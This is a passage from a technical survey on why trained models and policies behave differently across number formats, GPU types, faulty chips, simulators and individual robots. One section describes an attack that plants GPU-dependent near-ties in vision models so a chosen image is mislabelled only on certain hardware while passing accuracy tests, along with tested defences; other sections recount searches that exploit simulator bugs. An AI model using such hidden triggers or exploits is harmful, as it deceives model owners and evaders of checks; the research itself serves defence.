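FP16 is an older 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, three more than bfloat16, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. Qi and colleagues found that using FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller and the choice of training method almost irrelevant.

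FP16's extra digits leave it with a smaller range. Its largest number is 65,504, and Fuadi and colleagues found that values inside the language model Jais reach about 120,000, so the model produced infinities or undefined numbers in FP16. FP16 is therefore a good remedy only for models whose internal values stay within its range.

Higher precision in only one engine can help or hurt. When Qi and colleagues kept bfloat16 for training and switched the inference engine to 32-bit arithmetic, the run became stable, though generating answers took nearly three times as long. But *Defeating the Trainer-Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple task that a small model failed to learn with a 32-bit training engine and a bfloat16 inference engine. Fuadi and colleagues saw something similar when they compared an AMD GPU with an Nvidia GPU running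 in bfloat16. The first layer of a mixture-of-experts model chose the same experts on both GPUs 99.5% of the time when the AMD GPU also used bfloat16, but 92.9% of the time when it used 32-bit arithmetic. Using the same format in both engines seems to matter at least as much as using a precise one.

Yu and colleagues explain why exact importance weights can fail. In a mixture-of-experts model after training, the average of e^ε was about 7, but the average of its square was about 9 million, so a few tokens would dominate any update. Capping the weights prevents this but brings back some of the bias. They propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant. This cap is tighter for tokens the model is confident about, and so treats disagreements of the same size alike. It gave the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*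 likewise found that carefully combining caps with discarding some answers kept results close to VeXact's.

Developers can also remove the mismatch by making the training and inference engines produce bit-identical results. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a training run of Qwen3-1.7B that did this, and vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) matches another pair of engines by fixing every detail of execution that affects rounding. Exact matching made training about 2.4 times slower, according to *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025).

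Not everyone considers rounding the root of the problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows out of noisy updates, and reports stable training after lowering the learning rate whenever answers suddenly became longer. According to Lu, the KAT-Coder team blames variation within the inference engine, and this variation is about 100 times larger in mixture-of-experts models. The team had the engine recompute each old probability eight times and used the average, which kept a large model stable where other methods crashed after 60 to 80 steps. These results are compatible with the VeXact experiments. Rounding differences start the problem, noisy updates make it worse, and removing either may be enough to prevent a collapse.

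### Does the finished model depend on its engine?

Qi and colleagues argue that training optimizes the model as the training engine runs it, while users get the model as the inference engine runs it, and the best weights for one may not be the best for the other. They call the resulting loss the *deployment gap*, which is an instance gap between two configurations. Importance weights cannot close it because they correct the updates but still optimize the training engine's version of the model. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that training should directly optimize the model as the inference engine runs it.

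The argument is sound, but the evidence for a large gap is weak. Qi and colleagues cite their best bfloat16 run, which scored 34% on the AIME 2024 test, compared with 39% for FP16. These scores come from two separately trained models, and the bfloat16 method also learned more slowly, which could explain the difference. A direct test would run the same weights in both engines and compare the scores. The closest test in the same work compared number formats on a model before this training, and no format was consistently better. On AIME 2024 with long answers, the model scored 29.9% in bfloat16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit arithmetic.

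### The same training on different GPU types

The widely repeated comparison of GPU types comes from ByteDance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, describe four training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model that collapsed on Nvidia L20 GPUs. Lu's summary of their work gives the average of log(q/p) over the tokens that the inference engine chose, a common measure of the mismatch:

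| GPU type | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

Lu adds that a run collapsing on L20s could become stable at once when resumed on H20s. If so, whether a training run succeeds can depend on the GPU type.

Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the A100's figures. When the scores of two equally likely tokens shift by a small amount d relative to each other, this measure is about d²/8. The shift between GPU types in bfloat16 is typically below 0.1, which gives about 0.001 at most, and less for tokens the model predicts confidently. That is enough to explain the H20's figures but ten to a thousand times too small to explain the A100's. A software fault probably caused part of the difference. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* warns that versions of vLLM before 0.11.0 had a broken attention calculation on the A100 and similar GPUs,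 and Lu reports that switching off the affected feature greatly reduced the mismatch there. A run that is already collapsing would also have a high mismatch on any GPU. Liu and colleagues have since corrected some of their readings and limited their claims to the runs that support them, so the ranking of the three GPUs should not be taken as a property of the hardware.

Training on a different GPU type can also change a model without any collapse. Fuadi and colleagues ran the same teacher model on an AMD and an Nvidia GPU and trained one student to imitate each version, with every random choice fixed. The two students differed on 431 of about 14,000 MMLU test questions, or 3%. Small differences early in training normally lead to somewhat different weights, so the result doesn't mean that either student works better on its teacher's GPU.

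### Faulty chips

A digital result depends on the individual chip only when that chip is defective. When a chip miscalculates without reporting an error, engineers call it *silent data corruption*.

Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in ordinary processors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) traced missing files at Meta to a single core. That core returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, which is 156, but computed 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. A quick test can easily miss such a fault because it affects only certain inputs.

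Training a large language model uses many chips for a long time, which makes it more likely that one of them is faulty. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent errors. Their software made every calculation repeatable, so any difference had to come from the fault. They compared single calculations, single updates and longer stretches of training. The effect varied from machine to machine. Most errors in the calculations and gradients were small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and sometimes the loss suddenly jumped.

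The effect of a single wrong bit varies widely with its position. The number 0.5 in bfloat16 becomes about 0.504 if its last bit is wrong, and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the leading bit of its exponent is wrong. If this happens on one of 1,000 GPUs that average their gradients, the smaller error shrinks to about 0.000004 and is lost in the ordinary noise of training. The larger error is still enormous after averaging and can ruin the model on every GPU in one update.

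Errors between these extremes are harder to judge. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed undefined values that spread through the model, brief jumps in the loss, and permanent changes to the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that the errors with the largest immediate effect aren't always the most harmful, because some fade as training continues while smaller ones can bias later updates. Watching for jumps in the loss would therefore miss some of the damage.

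Altenbernd and colleagues tested a detector for suspicious updates on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that repeating the latest training step after an alarm largely prevented the damage. This suits intermittent faults, but a core like Meta's would make the same mistake again on the same numbers, so the repeated step would have to run on a different chip. *TrainSDC* also proposes a protection method. It kept results close to those of fault-free training when faults were rare, and training still converged when faults were frequent enough to make unprotected training diverge.

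In principle, a model could also adapt to a faulty chip, as analog networks adapt to theirs. The chip would have to make the same errors consistently and do enough of the training for the model to benefit from correcting them. One bad GPU among thousands does too little of the training for that. Ma and colleagues instead observed that the faulty machine had a lasting effect on the weights, and the finished model has those same weights on every healthy chip.

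### Programs tuned for speed

A program selected for its running time normally depends on the type of GPU it was timed on. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, by Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), describes a well-known early example, AlphaTensor, a system that searched for new ways to multiply matrices. When its reward included the measured time on a particular chip, it found different algorithms for Nvidia's V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2, and each gave a smaller speedup on the other chip. Every algorithm was mathematically valid, so only the speed depended on the chip.

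A program tuned for one GPU may run inefficiently on another, partly because GPUs have different numbers of processing blocks. The A100 has 108 and the common version of the H100 has 132. A program tuned for the A100 might divide its work into 108 equal pieces, which all run at once. On the H100, it would leave 24 blocks (18%) idle. A program with 132 pieces would suit the H100, but the A100 would need a second round for the last 24 pieces, and on average only 61% of its blocks would be busy. The results are correct in every case, apart from rounding.

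The best settings also depend on the size of the task. Thinking Machines had to use one fixed set of kernel settings for all batch sizes to get identical answers, and this was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. The loss was greater for very small batches. Some of the 20% loss occurred because the company had not fully optimized its kernel, so the figure overstates the benefit of tuning for each size.

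Tuning to the individual chip should matter much less. A slower chip slows most versions of a program by similar amounts, so the fastest version on one chip is usually at or near the top on the next. When the order does change, the versions involved were probably almost equally fast, so picking the wrong one loses little speed. The reported speed can still be misleading, since a program timed on an unusually fast chip will run more slowly on an average one.

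Loss of correctness is rarer and has different causes. Often the program won't run on the other GPU, which is easy to notice. For instance, it may use matrix instructions that the H100 has and the A100 lacks. A program can also give wrong results without warning because it relies on a detail that the other GPU doesn't share. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64, so a program that assumes 32 when it combines the threads' results can get its sums wrong on those AMD GPUs.

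vLLM's attention fault shows that such errors can survive in widely used software. The feature, called cascade attention, saves time when many requests begin with the same text, and it failed on the A100 and similar GPUs. People who tested it only on other types would have had no reason to suspect it. For any program that someone has tuned on one GPU type, whether by hand, by automatic search or with AI, a test on the new type should therefore check the answers as well as the time. The answers should agree within a tolerance, because a correct program may still round differently.

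### Dependence planted on purpose

Two GPU types can label the same image differently when a model's scores for two labels are nearly tied. Such near ties are rare by chance, but Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can create them deliberately. They altered three vision models so that a chosen image received different labels on two GPU types. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so ordinary accuracy tests would not detect the changes.

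The attack could matter to anyone who downloads a model, checks it on one type of GPU and then uses it on another. The attacker's chosen image would get the correct label during the check and the wrong one in use. The owner would not be able to reproduce the mistake on the first GPU. The mistake depends on the type of GPU, so it should occur on every healthy GPU of the affected type under the same conditions.

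The experiments covered five Nvidia devices from four generations, with 100 attempts for each pair of devices and each model. In 32-bit arithmetic, success rates averaged 94% to 100% for every device and model except ResNet-18 on an A100 and on a partition of an A100, which each averaged 75%. Those two devices produce bit-identical results for ResNet-18, which makes this kind of attack impossible between them, but every attempt succeeded when either was paired with one of the other three devices.

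It is harder to confine the mistake to one device while all the others stay correct. Möller and colleagues still succeeded in at least 90% of attempts for 11 of 14 combinations of model and device, and in 64% to 69% for the other three. Planting several images in one model was also harder. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective for larger sets.

Higher precision makes accidental differences much rarer but offers little protection against this attack. The attack worked about equally well in 32-bit and 16-bit formats, because an attacker can make the tie as close as necessary.

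Möller and colleagues tested several defences. The table gives the share of successful attacks that still worked afterwards:

| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the 32-bit model in mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of further training on clean data | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Changing the batch size was an unreliable defense. Depending on the model and the pair of GPUs, it left nearly all, about half, about a fifth or almost none of the attacks working. The two GPUs' rounding errors may still fall on opposite sides of the tie at the new batch size.

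Adding a little noise to every image worked better once the noise was large enough. The attacks still worked after changes of up to about 1,000 rounding steps, but quickly became less effective beyond that. For a 32-bit pixel value just below 1, that is about 0.00006, while the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004. Noise strong enough to disrupt many of these attacks might therefore be too faint to affect accuracy, though the owner would have to check this for each model.

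Möller and colleagues recommend further training as a defence. Even one small update normally shifts the scores by much more than a rounding difference, which breaks the tie. The image then gets the same label on both GPUs, though that label could be wrong. The owner has to make the update after receiving the model and then test the new version, because any earlier checks were done on the old one.

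## Why do solutions found in one simulator build fail in another?

Moving a robot's control program, or policy, to another simulator changes the physics. This is a bigger change than moving a language model to another GPU, which affects only the rounding. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator to train a simulated humanoid robot to imitate human movements. The robot succeeded in every attempt there, but in only 50% of attempts in MuJoCo and 23% in Genesis, two other simulators.

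### What a simulator approximates

A physics simulator divides time into short steps. In each step, it computes the forces on every body and uses them to update velocities and positions. The simplest way to do this, the Euler method, treats forces and velocities as constant during the step. For a part that swings back and forth with angular frequency ω, each step of length Δt multiplies the part's energy by

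1 + (ωΔt)²,

although the energy should stay the same. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy every second. A part that swings ten times per second has 51 times its original energy after one second. Other numerical methods are much more accurate, but all of them make errors that depend on the length of the step.

Collisions are harder to simulate because the forces change abruptly. Many simulators detect a collision only at the end of a step, when the two bodies already overlap, and then push them apart with a spring-like force. Suppose a 1 kg block hits the ground at 1 metre per second, and the ground pushes back with 10,000 newtons per metre of overlap. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the block can sink 1 mm before the simulator applies this force. The force then adds 0.005 joules to the block's 0.5 joules of kinetic energy. With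 steps of 0.01 seconds, the block can sink 1 cm, which adds 0.5 joules, so it can bounce back with twice its original energy.

Simulators also differ in how they model friction and in how long they spend looking for forces that satisfy all the contacts at once. Some leave out a motor's maximum current or the inertia of its rotor. Such shortcuts usually work well for ordinary motions, but a search tries many motions that no developer thought of and keeps those that score higher because of a simulation error.

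### From a flaw to a gait

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of searches with unexpected results. In one, Nick Cheney's team evolved simulated soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable.

The search produced robots with only a few cells. Like the block in the example, their lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots energy that their muscles had not produced. They vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

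Cheney's team increased the ground-contact damping, raised the minimum size of the robots and changed the formula for the time step. Lehman and colleagues don't say how the old robots scored after these changes, but the new minimum size alone probably excluded them. The same system also evolved robots that crawled like inchworms, with muscles that worked against each other, so robots could do the task without exploiting the flaw.

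Fixing one flaw in a simulator isn't always enough. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found arrangements that violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

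Lehman and colleagues describe several similar cases:

| Task | Flaw in the simulation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming (Karl Sims) | Numerical errors gave extra energy to creatures that twitched small body parts quickly | After a repair, creatures evolved realistic ways of moving |
| Jumping (Karl Sims) | Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together flew into the air | As above |
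| Stopping an aircraft on a carrier (Robert Feldt) | Forces too large for the computer to store could count as zero | No test on a real brake |
| Getting past walls in the video game NERO | A bug in the game engine let characters wiggle their way up walls | After a repair, characters walked around the walls |

Feldt's solution would have been disastrous on a real aircraft, since it scored well by applying an enormous force. But none of these accounts gives the score of an old solution on a repaired simulator or a real system, so the size of the instance gap remains unknown. The accounts do show what kinds of exploit occur, and that new searches run after the repairs can often succeed without them. Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so we cannot use their collection to estimate how common exploits are.

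### A bug that was also on the real console

An exploit found in simulation can also work on the real machine. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play Atari games in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. In the game Q\*bert, after one network completed the first level in a particular way, the game did not advance to the next. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising, to nearly a million points in some runs.

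This network's solution was unreliable even on the build where it evolved. The network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test runs, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The variation is large because the exploit often failed. According to TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, the network scored poorly in 22 of the 30 runs, which differed only in their starting conditions.

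In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player failed to reproduce the Q\*bert bug and suspected the emulator, but another later reported triggering it by hand on a console. The bug is therefore probably in the game program and affects every console that runs it. The original arcade machine runs a different program, and Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, doubted that it would behave the same way (BBC, *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*).

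The player on the console followed the network's moves, but the network itself never played there. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that comes closer to such a test. A camera watches the screen and a robot moves a real Atari joystick, though the game still runs in an emulator. Unlike the usual training environment, this game doesn't wait for the player. About 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, pass between a picture appearing on the screen and the joystick responding. A network trained without delay would always react ten frames late. Javed and colleagues trained their agents directly on the robots and suggest testing simulation-trained agents as future work.

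### Currents that only a simulator could supply

The analog circuits that John Koza's group evolved but could not build came from SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. A diode shows how such a simulator can allow impossible currents. The basic formula for the current I through a diode at voltage V is

I = Iₛ · (e^(V/V_T) − 1),

where V_T is 0.0259 volts at 27 °C. By default, SPICE sets Iₛ to 10⁻¹⁴ amperes and gives the diode no internal resistance. The formula then yields a reasonable 6 milliamperes at 0.7 volts, but about 600 amperes at 1 volt, which would destroy any ordinary small diode. A search that scores only the output voltage has no reason to avoid such currents.

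Gordon and Bentley add that the circuits evolved to operate at 27 °C, and that the search did not favour circuits that also worked at other temperatures. The current through a silicon junction at a fixed voltage rises by roughly 8% per degree, so at 47 °C it would be more than four times as large as at 27 °C. The group could not build these circuits, so the circuits never underwent a real change in temperature. But SPICE can simulate other temperatures, so it could have revealed this kind of temperature dependence without any hardware.

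Circuits evolved on real chips can fail in simulation. Adrian Stoica's group responded with *mixtrinsic evolution*, which tests some of the circuits in each generation in simulation and the others on hardware. A design that works in only one of the two is likely to die out within a few generations. The method requires reprogrammable hardware throughout the search, so it is less convenient than simulation alone.

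### New versions and changed settings

A new version of a simulator can change what a policy senses as well as how bodies move. Gymnasium, a library of standard tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a four-legged robot called Ant. Gymnasium's documentation warns that contact forces in this task have been reported to be always zero with versions of MuJoCo's Python interface after 2.0. A policy that relied on those readings would lose them after an upgrade, even if the robot's body moved as before.

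Lehman and colleagues describe how David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen accidentally disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm when they modified the simulator. Their searches for a controller then took five times as long. The evolved controllers still reached their targets, by turning the elbow slowly away and then whipping it back so that the whole arm swung round. The slower search and the odd movement revealed the fault in the new build, even though the controllers succeeded at the task.

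Few studies compare one trained policy on two releases of the same engine, but measurements of a single setting's effect are easier to find. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports that a humanoid policy's score for following recorded movements fell from 0.87 to 0.75 when the simulator checked for collisions between the robot's own body parts. Without that check, an arm can pass through a leg. Changing the shapes used for collisions accounted for about 0.02, and raising the number of solver rounds from 10 to 100 had no measurable effect. A build's version number alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a policy will work on it.

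Using the same setting in two simulators doesn't guarantee the same physics either. *SKooP* (2026) reports that Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, and that this causes failure in MuJoCo. The comparison of the simulators therefore normally used a small positive value. With that value, a legged robot followed forward and sideways speed commands about equally well in both, but followed turning commands less accurately in MuJoCo.

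### The same policy in different engines

Lei and colleagues give the most detailed figures on changing simulation engines. They trained policies on 14 movements without randomizing the simulation's physical properties. They counted an attempt as a failure if the robot's average position error ever exceeded half a metre.

| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
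|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

The average success rate was 99% in the training simulator and 30% in the others, an instance gap of about 0.68. Policies transferred poorly even between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which both come from Nvidia and use its PhysX engine. This result may be more informative than the comparison with MuJoCo for someone upgrading from the older Isaac Gym.

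Other recent tests found almost no gap. *UniLab* (2026) compares two simulators, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, on four tasks for a Unitree G1 humanoid. For each task, one policy was trained in each simulator, then tested 100 times in both. The policies always succeeded at walking, dancing and flipping off a wall. In a shuttle run, success fell from 100% to 92% when the policy trained in MotrixSim ran in the other simulator, and from 97% to 91% for the one trained in MuJoCoUni. *UniLab* counts an attempt as successful if it doesn't end early, which can hide a loss of precision. In the wall flip, the average error in joint positions rose by 33% for one policy and 44% for the other, but the robot had enough margin to finish.

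*∇Mimic* likewise found no measurable loss when fully trained policies moved from the simulator NablaEngine to MuJoCo Warp. Policies from early in training scored up to about 0.01 higher in their original simulator. This gap shrank with further training, although adaptation to the simulator might have been expected to widen it. It probably shrank because early policies barely managed some movements, so even a small difference between simulators could make them fail.

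It isn't clear why these results differ so much from those of Lei and colleagues. Careful matching of settings can't fully explain the difference, since *PolySim* also aligns friction, motor settings and time steps between simulators. One possible reason is that many *UniLab* tasks use domain randomization of properties such as mass and friction. The simulators in the two more favourable studies may also be more alike.

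A policy's good score in a second simulator is weak evidence that the policy is good if that simulator's errors make the task easier. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet slowly slid in MuJoCo under the same policy. Changing MuJoCo's friction settings reduced the sliding and the tracking error, but only by giving the feet unrealistically good grip.

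Some tests also leave out the difficult part. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moves a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to the Newton engine. The Newton test used simplified shapes for the mug's handle and the robot's finger pads, and a standard lifting movement once the fingers touched the handle. The gripper rarely knocked the mug over, which is evidence that the approach worked but doesn't show whether the grip would hold.

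Chance differences between training runs can also look like a simulator gap. *PhySA* (2026) tests a method meant to make humanoid robots move more smoothly. The method reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% in one MuJoCo run, but by an average of only 2.2% in three Isaac runs. Three repeat runs in MuJoCo gave an average reduction of only 7.2%, so most of the apparent gap was between runs in the same simulator. Neither average reduction was statistically significant.

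### Adding noise to what should not matter

Robot researchers were trying to work around simulator errors in the 1990s. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) recommended regularly testing evolved designs on real hardware. They also argued that noise can help a search by smoothing out abrupt differences in score between similar designs, and mentioned work on using noise to ease the move from simulation to reality.

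Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, described a systematic way to use noise in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). The designer chooses a small set of real effects sufficient for the task, such as how a distance sensor responds to a wall. A *minimal simulation* models these effects roughly and varies them slightly from trial to trial, so that the controller tolerates small errors in them. Everything else in the simulation varies so much between trials that a controller cannot rely on it.

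For Cheney's soft robots, this would mean randomly changing how hard the ground pushes back when a cell sinks into it, and sometimes removing the extra energy. Suppose the vibrating gait worked in half of these random versions. Its chance of succeeding in ten trials in a row would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, while a robot that really crawled could pass all ten. The search must therefore reward reliable success, because a few very good trials could still produce a high average.

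Jakobi used this method to evolve one controller that performed a simple memory task on a small wheeled robot, and another that steered a camera-equipped robot towards a triangle and away from a square. Both worked on the real robots, even though the simulations were little more than look-up tables.

Each candidate needs many trials, but each trial can be very fast because a minimal simulation leaves out so much detail. The method mainly requires effort and knowledge from the designer. The search can still exploit a simulator error if the designer treats it as a reliable effect. Randomizing a real, useful effect prevents the controller from using it. For tasks such as handling soft objects, a small but sufficient set of effects may be hard to find.

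### Learning where the simulator is right

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux suggest measuring where the simulator goes wrong. Let F(c) be the score of controller c in simulation, and D(c) the difference between its behaviour in simulation and on the real robot. Measuring D for every candidate would take far too many real trials, so the method estimates it:

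1. Test a few controllers on the robot and measure D for each.
2. Fit a model that predicts D for an untested controller from how it behaves in simulation.
3. Search for controllers with a high F and a low predicted D.
4. From time to time, test another controller on the robot and update the model.

The search treats F and the predicted D as separate goals and returns a range of compromises between them. For example, one gait might cover 1.5 metres in simulation with a predicted error of 1.2 metres, and another might cover 1 metre with a predicted error of 0.1 metres. An ordinary search would return the first, but the second is safer because it should cover at least 0.9 metres on the real robot if the prediction is right.

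Koos and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, about ten experiments on the real robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well. Unlike Jakobi's method, this approach doesn't require the designer to know in advance which parts of the simulation are unreliable.

The method requires a real robot during the search, and tests that won't damage it. The model's predictions are least reliable for behaviours unlike any tested so far, which is often where a search finds new exploits. Because the method avoids behaviours that the simulator gets wrong, it can miss a gait that would work well on the robot but looks poor in simulation. If the simulator changes, the model of D needs new predictions from the new build, but the recorded robot trials remain useful. These trials usually come from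 a single robot, so the model may also learn that robot's peculiarities.

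## Does a policy learned on one robot work on another of the same model?

Robots of the same model share a design but differ slightly in friction, wear and calibration, so two of them can respond differently to the same command. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to lift a box onto a desk. It succeeded in 98% of attempts on the robot arm that supplied the training data, but in only 18% on another arm of the same model. Other policies have been transferred between robots of the same model with little visible loss of performance.

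### How robots of one model differ

| Difference | Effect |
|---|---|
| Joint friction, which changes with wear | The joint stops nearer to or further from its target |
| Backlash (play in the gears) | The gripper's position depends on which way the joint last turned |
| Cable tension | Cables pull the arm off target, by a different amount in each pose |
| Offset in a joint's angle sensor | Every reported angle is wrong by the same amount |
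| Delay in the electronics | The robot responds later |
| Camera position | Objects appear in a different part of the image |

Friction matters because of how a robot holds a position. In the standard controller, which Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, compare to a spring and damper, a motionless joint gets a torque of

K × (target angle − measured angle),

where K is called the *gain*. Suppose K is 50 newton-metres per radian and friction can resist up to 0.5 newton-metres. The joint can then stop 0.01 radians, or 0.57°, short of its target. With twice the friction, it can stop 1.15° short. A person who demonstrates a task by remote control sees the arm stop short and aims a little further. A policy trained on those commands learns a correction for that robot's friction, much as a network trained on one analog chip learns a correction for that chip's errors.

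A sensor offset is harder to notice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, describe it with two equations:

true angle = commanded angle + δ

reported angle = true angle − δ.

Suppose δ is 1° at a shoulder joint 0.7 metres from the gripper. The policy commands 30°, the joint turns to 31°, and the sensor reports 30°. The gripper is out of place by

0.7 m × 1 × π/180 = 0.012 m,

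or 12 mm. The same offset in a wrist joint 0.2 metres from the gripper would move it by only 3.5 mm. The reported angles look exactly as they did in training, so only a camera can reveal the error. An error of 12 mm hardly matters when the robot drops a shirt on a table, but a plug would miss its socket.

Zhang and colleagues added random offsets of this kind to real robots performing four precise tasks. Average success fell from 89% to 5%, even though the robots had up to six attempts each time.

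### The same commands on two arms

Lee and colleagues used two Franka Research 3 arms, one made in 2022 and one in 2024. Both ran the same control software with the same settings for inertia and gravity. The team recorded the commands for one movement of 180 steps and replayed them 50 times from the same starting pose. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the arm used for the recording and 32.6 mm on the other. Nothing corrected the movement during a replay, so these errors show how differently the two arms respond to the same commands.

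The team then collected 50 demonstrations of the box task on one arm and used them to train two versions of a policy. Both started from π0.5, a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The table shows their success over 50 attempts:

| What the policy outputs | Training arm | New arm |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands | 98% | 18% |
| Changes in hand position, which an adapter turns into commands | 96% | 84% |

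A control command tells the controller how far to move the hand at each step, and the hand usually moves less than that. The second policy predicts how far the hand really moved in the demonstrations. To use it on a particular arm, the team first had the arm make ten short random movements, which took less than a minute, and fitted the formula

command = W × change in position + b.

The adapter also adjusts W and b after every step, by comparing the command it sent with the movement that followed.

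Suppose the training arm covers 80% of each commanded distance and the new arm covers 60%. To move the training arm's hand 10 mm, the demonstrator must command 12.5 mm, so a command policy learns to output 12.5 mm. The new arm then moves only 7.5 mm per step, and after 20 steps it is 50 mm short of a 200 mm reach. The policy that outputs the intended hand movement instead gives 10 mm, which the adapter converts to a command of 16.7 mm, and the new arm's hand moves 10 mm.

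A policy that predicts changes in position still needs the adapter. In this example, the new arm would move only 6 mm if it received the 10 mm directly as a command. When Lee and colleagues sent predicted changes directly as commands, policies trained partly or wholly on data from a different model of arm had a 0% success rate. On the box task, success fell to 15% without the adapter's updates during use and to 0% without its initial calibration.

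A command policy can also be corrected. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, measured how the training robot and the new robot responded to six small test movements, and rescaled the commands accordingly. In the example, this gives 12.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 16.7 mm, the same command as the adapter's. Lee and colleagues did not test a corrected command policy, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 18% to 84% came from the choice of output and how much from calibrating the new arm. Predicting changes in position does have the practical advantage that nobody needs to measure the training robot. Its main weakness is that a change in position doesn't specify how hard to push, which matters in tasks that depend on force.

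### What one new arm leaves open

It is unknown why the two arms differ. Wear, manufacturing and cable tension are all plausible causes, but Lee and colleagues did not measure them separately. They did show that a change in how strongly an arm responds can reduce success this much by itself. When they multiplied the controller's gain by 1.5, the command policy's success fell from 98% to 0%, because the arm reached too far and missed the box. Halving the gain reduced success to 25%. Adding metal to the box to raise its weight from 90 to 530 grams also reduced success to 0%. The version with the adapter succeeded at least 92% of the time in all three tests.

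The 50 attempts measure success on the new arm fairly well, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 31%, but they were all on the same arm. If we count that arm as one failure in a sample of one, the share of all such arms on which the command policy would fail could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The drop of 80 percentage points is therefore only a rough guide to the instance gap. The two arms were also made two years apart, so arms from a single production batch might be more alike.

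### Other robots of one model

Other tests suggest that the loss varies widely between units and tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-armed robot with dexterous hands to assemble a ring. The policy succeeded in 95% of attempts at the workstation where they had collected the demonstrations, but in 70% and 10% at two new, uncalibrated workstations. Testing at only one of the new workstations could have been very misleading.

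*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports tests on AgiBot G2 robots, which have two arms. An operator watched one robot work and took over when it went wrong, and the policy learned from these corrections. It was then tested 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data:

| Task | Success before the corrections | Success after corrections on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 36% | 86% |
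| Folding a T-shirt | 65% | 77% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16% | 1% |
| Assembling a stool with screws | 63% | 2% |
| Packing a phone in its box | 2% | 2% |

The training improved performance on new robots in two tasks and made it much worse in two others. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's environment and one operator's habits. The results don't separate these causes from differences between the robots themselves, and they don't include success on the training robot, so the size of the instance gap is unknown.

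Further training on one robot did much less harm when the policy had already learned from many robots. In the same experiments, after reinforcement learning on a single robot, the policy had success rates of 76% to 95% on the two new robots, between 3 points lower and 16 points higher than before. The method kept the original policy fixed and learned only small, limited changes to its movements, which probably helped limit the harm.

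Even so, a shared policy doesn't work equally well on every unit. During one training run with 96 robots, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most. The policy was changing during the run and the workstations may have differed, so the hardware is only one possible reason for the difference.

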